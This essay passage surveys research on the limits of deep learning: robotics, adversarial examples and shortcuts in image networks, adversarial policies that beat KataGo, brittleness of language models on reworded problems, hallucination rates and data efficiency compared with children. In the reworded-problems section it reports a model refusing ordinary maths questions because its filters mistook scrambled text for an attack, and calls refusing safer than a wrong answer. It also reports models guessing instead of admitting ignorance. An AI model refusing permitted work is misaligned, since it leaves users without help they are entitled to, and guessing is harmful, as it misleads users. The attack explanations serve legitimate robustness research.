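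Language models can partly make up for not updating their weights by using information in their input. An agent can write notes about a project and read them the next day. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending the student away after the first mistake, and giving the next one written instructions. He argued that no instructions would be good enough. The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Notes may help a lot with office work, where much of what a new employee learns is where things are and who wants what.

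Companies still improve their models largely by releasing new versions, such as the two 6.2 models from OpenAI that Mowshowitz mentions in November 2026. A model can adapt within a task, and its developer can update it between releases, but an individual agent is still much worse at lasting learning on the job than at reasoning. Of Pinker's conditions, the one about a stable environment still applies most strongly to office work.

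### Physical work

Robots constantly face changing environments, and they cannot reverse some mistakes, such as breaking a glass. For decades, industrial robots avoided these problems by repeating fixed movements in spaces arranged around them. A general-purpose robot has to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms.

The main recent approach starts with a network pretrained on images and text and trains it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it produces movements as well as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), trained this way, succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations absent from the robot training data, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which lacked that pretraining. Knowledge from the web had carried over to the robot's movements, a kind of transfer that Pinker's "idiot savant" should not be capable of.

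In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. A robot running the model could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though not reliably. When trained on data from about 100 homes and other places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. This suggests that a new home is not in itself a fundamental obstacle.

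In November 2025, the same company let robots practise tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and trained the model on the results and on people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. But the company trained specialised versions for these tasks, so some of the improvement came with a loss of generality.

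Products for the home were further behind. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried it at the time found that a person with a headset was controlling it remotely for every task she saw. 1X planned to collect training data from such sessions.

Pinker gave a reason to expect slow progress here, which is that a system has to learn about the physical world by interacting with it, and can do so only as fast as physical events happen. A proof checker can test a great many attempts while a robot folds one shirt. Developers can partly get around this by training robots in simulation, which runs faster than real time, and by pooling data from many robots. Simulation works well for walking, because the physics of legs and floors is fairly simple, but less well for cloth, food and cables, which bend and stick in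 ways that are hard to simulate accurately.

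## Whether the systems are brittle

A brittle system does a task well but fails when the task changes in a small or irrelevant way. Pinker and Marcus were right that the deep networks of the 2010s were brittle. The best later models cope better with reworded questions and unfamiliar kinds of images. But defences against deliberate attacks are still partial, and in 2026 many models still gave the usual answer to altered versions of a famous puzzle.

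The charge covers three different failures, which a network that reads road signs can illustrate:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. An attacker might put a carefully computed sticker on a stop sign.
- A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. The network might recognise stop signs by the street corners behind them, and miss one that stands in a field.
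- Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the training cases and the cases a system meets in use. A network trained on summer photographs might do worse in snow, even though nobody is attacking it.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a wrong answer of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried. AlexNet, for example, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065, which is too small to see.

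Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51 percent right. Much smaller adversarial changes brought its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others between 2 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the pair, so the weakness was not just an accident of one training run.

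Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation based on weighted sums. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker changes every input by just 0.01, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. All the changes then push the unit's total in the same direction, and together they move it by

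1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

which can be enough to change the answer. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.03. The effect of the attack grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph can easily contain 100,000 numbers.

An attacker can use backpropagation to find whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase a deep network's error, and then change every pixel slightly in that direction. This made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training on such examples reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent, though the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes was still very high.

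Adversarial examples also fool models that are not deep. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier that told 3s from 7s and had no hidden layers, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. But their explanation, which relies on linearity, is incomplete for deep networks. A network of rectified linear units acts like one weighted sum only within small regions of possible inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, and tends to cross more than a path in a random direction.

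Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the mistaken labels. The new network classified unaltered photographs fairly well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify cats, although people cannot see them.

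### Shortcuts

LeCun and colleagues had described image networks as combining edges into parts and parts into objects, which suggests that they recognise things by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while the network ResNet-50 did so 22.1 percent of the time.

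Texture is a shortcut that works well on ImageNet. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they were arranged, still had the right label among its top five predictions 70 percent of the time. A network could therefore do well in training without learning much about shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. The same network design, trained on these images, chose the shape 81 percent of the time. It was also more accurate on almost every kind of image distortion they tried. The reliance on texture came from the training data, so it is poor evidence that such networks cannot learn shape.

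Shortcuts can be dangerous in medicine. In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would soon outperform radiologists. Two years later, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 percent did. They scored the network by how often it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

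The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule based only on which institution each X-ray came from would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A separate network could identify the institution for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from New York and the National Institutes of Health. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

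That the institution was recognisable does not prove that the pneumonia detector used it. Zech and colleagues therefore trained new detectors on sets of X-rays that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, National Institutes of Health | Score at the same institutions | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
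| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the institution was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the detector did better on data from the institutions it was trained on and worse on data from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the detectors used the institution as a shortcut. A hospital that chose a detector using the usual kind of test set, drawn from the same institutions as the training data, would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

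### Distribution shift

Accuracy can also fall without an attacker or an obvious shortcut. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the label checkers the same instructions. Most models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test.

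| Model | Original test | New test | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original test. The results did not fit another possible explanation, that researchers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit the original test images. In that case, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, since they came after more rounds of such choices. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones tended to lose slightly less. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

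Both camps can cite this result. Sceptics can point out that a difference people would hardly notice set the best model back by about five years' worth of progress. Optimists can reply that the progress was real, since models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

Part of the drop came from the way the new test was made. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the images using noisy estimates of how often people agreed with each label, which made the new test harder than intended. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The remaining drop is much weaker evidence of brittleness than the original figure.

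### The Go programs

Go programs might be expected to be robust, because they play far better than any human and train against an opponent that is trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

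The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly apart from this trick. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

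KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- Training on ring positions stopped the original adversary, but a new one still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games against it at a lower but still superhuman search setting.
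- Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either.

The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more deeply. But each program, though far better than people on average, learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, which people can easily explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about such positions.

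### Reworded maths problems

Marcus had argued that networks do well only near their training examples. Researchers test this in language models by rewording problems the models can solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models generally did somewhat worse on the new versions.

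Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

Changing the names and numbers in a problem only slightly lowers the scores of at least some later models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on 1,000 such variations, and its score fell by only 1.3 points. Apple's test problems had been public for more than a year by then, so developers may have trained on similar ones.

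Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made a harder test from problems in the AIME, an American maths contest. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or mixing in the words of another problem. They told the models how to undo each change, and the mathematics stayed the same.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
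| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. Refusing is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it is still a failure caused by an irrelevant change. The smaller models often failed when the change broke words into separate letters. Language models receive text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so this scrambling is harder for them than for a person with a pencil. Even Gemini scored only 65 percent when the text wound up and down a grid, compared with 99 percent when it wound back and forth.

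Ordinary rewording can still sometimes cause errors on difficult problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one contest problem fell from 100 to 60 percent after rephrasing. They chose their examples to show that such failures exist, so the size of this drop is not typical.

### Long puzzles

Apple researchers made a different criticism of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), using puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that such puzzles let researchers check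 each step as well as the final answer.

The reasoning models did well on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help much.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself caused some of the failures. Several versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, yet the researchers counted the models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could solve large Hanoi puzzles by writing a short program that lists the moves.

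The point about the river puzzle is correct. The output limit is a weaker explanation, because models were already failing on puzzles small enough for the solutions to fit within it. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models still had trouble with about eight disks, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

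A model can have the right method and still fail suddenly as the puzzle grows. If it gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, it will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36 percent of the time and solve the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2 percent of the time. The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by writing out every step, but much weaker evidence that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

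### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Models have more trouble when a small change to a problem also changes the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes edits that make famous puzzles trivial. One well-known puzzle asks how many of 100 lockers are open after many people have opened and closed them according to a rule, and the answer is 10. The edited version requires none of the usual reasoning, but Google's Gemini still answered 10. The people who edited the puzzles had instructions to check that large models got the new versions wrong, and to start again if the models got them right. The collection therefore shows that models can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

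*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they repeated the solution to the original. Prompting them to reason in a more structured way helped, but they still did worse on the altered puzzles.

Models can also fail when a problem is changed so that it has no answer. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, analysed which changes did most to make models fail on olympiad problems. In 43 percent of cases, the most damaging change was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct response was that no solution existed. Changes to the surface wording were the most damaging in 10 percent of cases or less. These figures come from only seven problems.

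They also tested two small models on contradictory versions of easier contest problems. One never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44 percent of them it gave the answer to the original problem. The other reached its text limit in 79 percent of attempts. Larger models may do better, but failing to check a question before answering it is a more serious fault than making mistakes when names are changed.

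### Guessing

A mistake does more harm if the user gets no warning of it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to measure how often models guess. A model can answer a question or say that it doesn't know. The company calculates a hallucination rate by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finding the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

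Artificial Analysis reported the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in October and November 2026. The other three rates come from its *All evaluations*.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
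| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |

A model with a higher rate of guessing when it does not know the answer can still give fewer wrong answers if it knows more. Suppose one model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, as Claude Fable 5.2 did at its best setting, and guesses on half of the other 21. It gives 10 or 11 wrong answers. A model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses on 15 percent of the other 80 gives 12.

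A model's factual knowledge and its tendency to guess are partly separate. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's best model at the time led the overall ranking because it seldom guessed, while models from xAI and OpenAI did well because they had more factual knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, also guesses at a low rate, so a model does not need to be large to decline questions it can't answer. How often a model guesses depends heavily on its training and on the setting the user picks.

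### Which failures shrank with scale

Training on more varied data greatly reduced the effects of distribution shift on image models. In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet. On a test of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 88.9 percent and ResNet-101 scored 37.7. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings, so the test was less of a shift for CLIP. Training on varied data is a practical solution for anything common on the web, but not for situations that are really new.

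Image networks also came to rely less on texture as a shortcut. Google's ViT-22B (2023), an image network with 22 billion weights, classified images by shape rather than texture 87 percent of the time, fairly close to the human figure. But scale does not remove every shortcut. More X-rays from the same two institutions would not have stopped the pneumonia detector from using the institution as a clue.

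Adversarial examples have been much harder to get rid of. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks to resist attacks on small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers label nearly all the unaltered photographs correctly, but the best resistant network labeled only 74 percent of the attacked ones correctly. The researchers extrapolated that accuracy on attacked photographs would level off at about 90 percent, and thought it would be impractical to approach this limit through scale alone.

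The best language models seem to have become less sensitive to changes in names, numbers and wording. The tendency to give a remembered answer to a changed question has been more persistent, and larger models do not reliably guess less often.

### Whether people are brittle too

Optimists sometimes reply that people also fail after small changes. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Language models can miss a false premise in a very similar way. People are also slightly susceptible to adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool many networks at once, and found that the changes also misled people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second.

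But people and models often fail in different cases. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues gave trained people both the original ImageNet test and the one Recht's team had built. The people did equally well on both, while every model did worse on the new one.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with 100 adults on riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In an altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

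| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

Models and people had almost the same overall scores but made different mistakes. The models answered altered riddles as if the original trick were still there, while people overlooked tricks in the riddles that had them. Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

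The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had to answer without extended reasoning, while people could take as long as they liked. Fascendini and colleagues also left out people's answers to riddles they already knew, where a person would be most likely to make the same mistake. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 91 percent right overall.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this uneven pattern of ability "jagged intelligence". It makes models hard to judge by human standards. A person who can solve an olympiad problem can almost certainly work out that three days after Friday is Monday, but a model that can solve the same problem may still get the day wrong.

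The fact that people also make mistakes is a good reply to the claim that any silly error proves a lack of intelligence, but it does little to address worries about reliability. When optimists pointed out that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, Marcus replied that people built computers to do such things without errors. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so the ring trick can be used against every copy of the same version of KataGo, whereas a trick that beats one Go professional might fail against the next.

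## How much data a learner needs

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given level of skill. Critics say that deep learning is far less efficient than people, and Marcus listed its need for data first among his ten concerns. Language is the most closely studied case because psychologists and linguists were arguing about how children learn it from so little data long before language models existed.

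### Pinker's comparison with children

In the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, "or about 10,000 years of continuous speech", whereas children "get pretty good after 3 years".

The conversion into years is about right. Someone who talked for 16 hours a day at 150 words a minute would produce about 53 million words a year and need 9,500 years to reach half a trillion. But the word count is too high, because OpenAI collected about half a trillion tokens of text but trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, which is about 225 billion words.

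But nobody talks to a child for 16 hours a day. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that a child hears about 50 million words by age five. At that rate, a child would need 22,500 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. The psychologist Michael Frank, in *Why do LLMs learn so much slower* (2023), estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. By that estimate, GPT-3 was trained on 6,000 to 60,000 times as many words as a three-year-old has heard. Pinker's figures imply a ratio of only about 3,300, so he understated the gap.

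The gap between the amount of language models train on and the amount children hear has since grown. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. That is perhaps 27 trillion words, about 900,000 times as many as a three-year-old has heard.

These ratios compare learners with different skills. A three-year-old can't answer trivia questions or translate French, and Frank lists this difference as one possible explanation of the gap. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and a word count leaves out that information. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. But blind children also learn to talk, so the amount of visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

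### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children in the same community arrive at much the same one. He concluded, in what is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, that children must be born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on which grammars they consider.

The standard example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could infer the rule "move the first 'is' to the front" or the rule "move the 'is' of the main clause to the front". Both work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry":

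- Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"
- Moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but never the one the first rule predicts. If they had rarely or never heard such questions, something other than the examples must have ruled out that rule. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that sentences that could rule it out are less rare than this argument assumes.

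Every learner that generalises has some bias. Marcus's networks, for example, always put 0 at the end when they copied binary numbers. The dispute is about whether children need a bias specific to language. Large language models produce grammatical English without a built-in grammar, which is good evidence that a general learner can acquire grammar from text. But their training text contains a great many questions that reveal grammatical rules, so their success doesn't show that a general learner could acquire grammar from what a child hears.

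### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, tests what language models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child hears. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

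The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, scored 81 percent on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. A model can therefore learn most of the grammar that BLiMP covers from about as many words as a child hears.

The word limits make the models look more efficient than they are, because they train on the same text many times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child, and that the contest has limited models to about ten passes since 2025. Ten passes over 100 million words still add up to 20 times what a child hears by the age of five. GPT-BERT also took two thirds of its training text from two collections outside the contest's own. A much larger language model wrote one of them,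 Cosmopedia, and the contest doesn't count the words that model learned from.

Scores have been lower under the stricter rules. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that the organisers' versions of GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word track scored between 75 and 79 percent in 2026. The limit on passes is probably part of the reason, although the training text and scoring method also differed.

Small models lag much further behind in understanding than in grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but did worse than it on language-understanding tasks. As of September, the leading entry in the 10-million-word track of the 2026 contest came from an AI system that carried out its own research. Yang, Zhu and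 colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare this system's two models with eight other leading entries. All ten scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP, but between 36 and 41 percent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5 percent.

The models also do badly on the constructions central to the poverty of the stimulus argument. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored barely above chance on forming questions, whether researchers trained it on 10 million words or 50 million. In another experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to follow the main-clause rule. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contests have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but have not confirmed it either, because a better general learner might still succeed.

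### One child's head-camera video

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler part of language learning, connecting words with things. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video yielded about 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances by adults, according to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025).

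One network turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the image and utterance came from the same moment, and less similar otherwise. The training data had no labels showing which object a word referred to. If adults say "ball" in many different scenes and a ball is the main thing those scenes share, the word's list ends up close to the lists for images of balls.

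In the test, the model had to pick which of four images matched a word. PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* reports that it was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This was close to the score of CLIP, which was trained on far more data. The model's accuracy fell to 34.7 percent on pictures of objects from outside the video, so much of what it learned was specific to one family's belongings, such as their ball and car.

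The 61 hours were less than 1 percent of the boy's waking time, so in that respect the model's task was harder than his. But it received written words, whereas a baby first has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. It also went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this last advantage by training a model on the recordings once, in chronological order, with a small store of earlier moments to revisit. This model still learned word meanings, and came much closer to the results of repeated training than earlier methods of this kind.

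Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. The study supports this for common nouns. It did not test grammar, and many words children learn, such as "want" or "because", do not name objects.

### New letters from one example

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) to measure how well people and machines learn from a single example. A participant saw one new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The machines were first trained on either 30 other alphabets or only five.

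The most successful program in 2015 was Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the pen-stroke program described earlier. It worked out several ways someone could have drawn the example, then checked which of the 20 drawings those movements could best reproduce. When the researchers removed its ability to build characters from several strokes, its error rate rose from 3.3 to 14 percent.

| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
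|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% (no practice alphabets) | |
| BPL, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network, 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| AttentiveMatcher, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% |
| AttentiveMatcher with rotated characters | 1.8% | 4.9% |

*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes AttentiveMatcher, a network that uses attention to compare two images part by part. Trained on 30 alphabets, it did better than people. With five it did far worse, until its designers added copies of the training characters turned on their sides or upside down and treated each copy as a new character. Neural networks can therefore learn a new character from one example, but the designers had to supply a suitable architecture and a way to get more training data from the same handwriting.

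Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, objected that practising on 30 alphabets is unrealistic because most people know only one or a few. They had also set four other tasks, including drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters that would fit an alphabet. Judges could tell BPL's drawings of new examples from people's only 52 percent of the time. No neural network had attempted all five tasks by 2019. But BPL also had extra help, because it learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images.

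### Whether evolution did some of the training

A common reply to the critics is that people don't start from nothing. Natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison would add that experience to the child's three years. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum agree that people "never learn anything from scratch" the way many networks do.

Evolution cannot have done the same job as pretraining, though, because the human genome is too small. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much. Genes can specify how the brain is organised, what infants pay attention to and how connections change with experience, but not the strength of every connection or the vocabulary of English.

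The reply is fair to the networks, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If evolution explains why children need so little data, children start with useful structure, as Chomsky and Pinker said. It is still unclear whether that structure is specific to language, and whether engineers must build it in by hand or can find it through training.

### Pretraining once and generating data

Developers can also reply that a model needs pretraining only once. It can then perform many tasks given a few examples, as GPT-3 did, and developers can copy its weights, whereas every child has to learn to talk separately. For an office task that resembles something on the web, the relevant amount of data is therefore often the few examples in the user's request, and by that measure a language model can be as efficient as a person.

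But this efficiency depends on the earlier training. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test small models by giving them examples in the input, but found that 100 million words of training were too few for models to reliably develop the ability to use them. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly what a child would hear in 190 to 375 years. Pretraining also helps less with tasks that have little in common with the pretraining data.

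Self-play lets a program learn chess without human examples, because the rules determine who won each game. But AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Self-play therefore makes data easy to generate without making the learner efficient.

Generated data can help even without such a check, as the rotated characters and the artificial tables used to pretrain TabPFN did. In both cases, people knew enough about the task to produce useful variations. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that recombining text in new ways can partly make up for a small dataset. When a large language model writes the text, however, the method saves less data than it seems to, because the small model also benefits from the data the large one was trained on.

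### Whether people learn this way, and whether machines need to

Pinker used the comparison with children as evidence about how people learn. In the same essay, he treated whether scaling is useful as a separate question of engineering, since an aeroplane can fly without working like a bird. Aaronson, who was much more optimistic about scaling, used the same analogy.

On how people learn, the evidence favours Pinker. Children learn language from thousands of times fewer words than large language models do, and the kind of input seems to matter for children in ways it doesn't for models. Pinker points out that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. GPT-2 models, by contrast, got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words from Wikipedia as on 4.3 million from conversations with children. If pictures or a teacher explained children's efficiency,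 adding them should help models, but it has not yet helped much in the BabyLM contests. This is only weak evidence against those explanations, since few teams tried pictures, and captioned photographs provide much less than a child's experience does.

Needing a lot of data is an engineering problem only when data is scarce or expensive. *Will Scaling Work?*, written as a dialogue, includes a sceptic who argues that if models reason poorly after reading what a person would see in 20,000 years, even two billion years' worth of data may not be enough. But models trained this way have since solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, so needing far more data than a child does has not prevented them from reasoning well.

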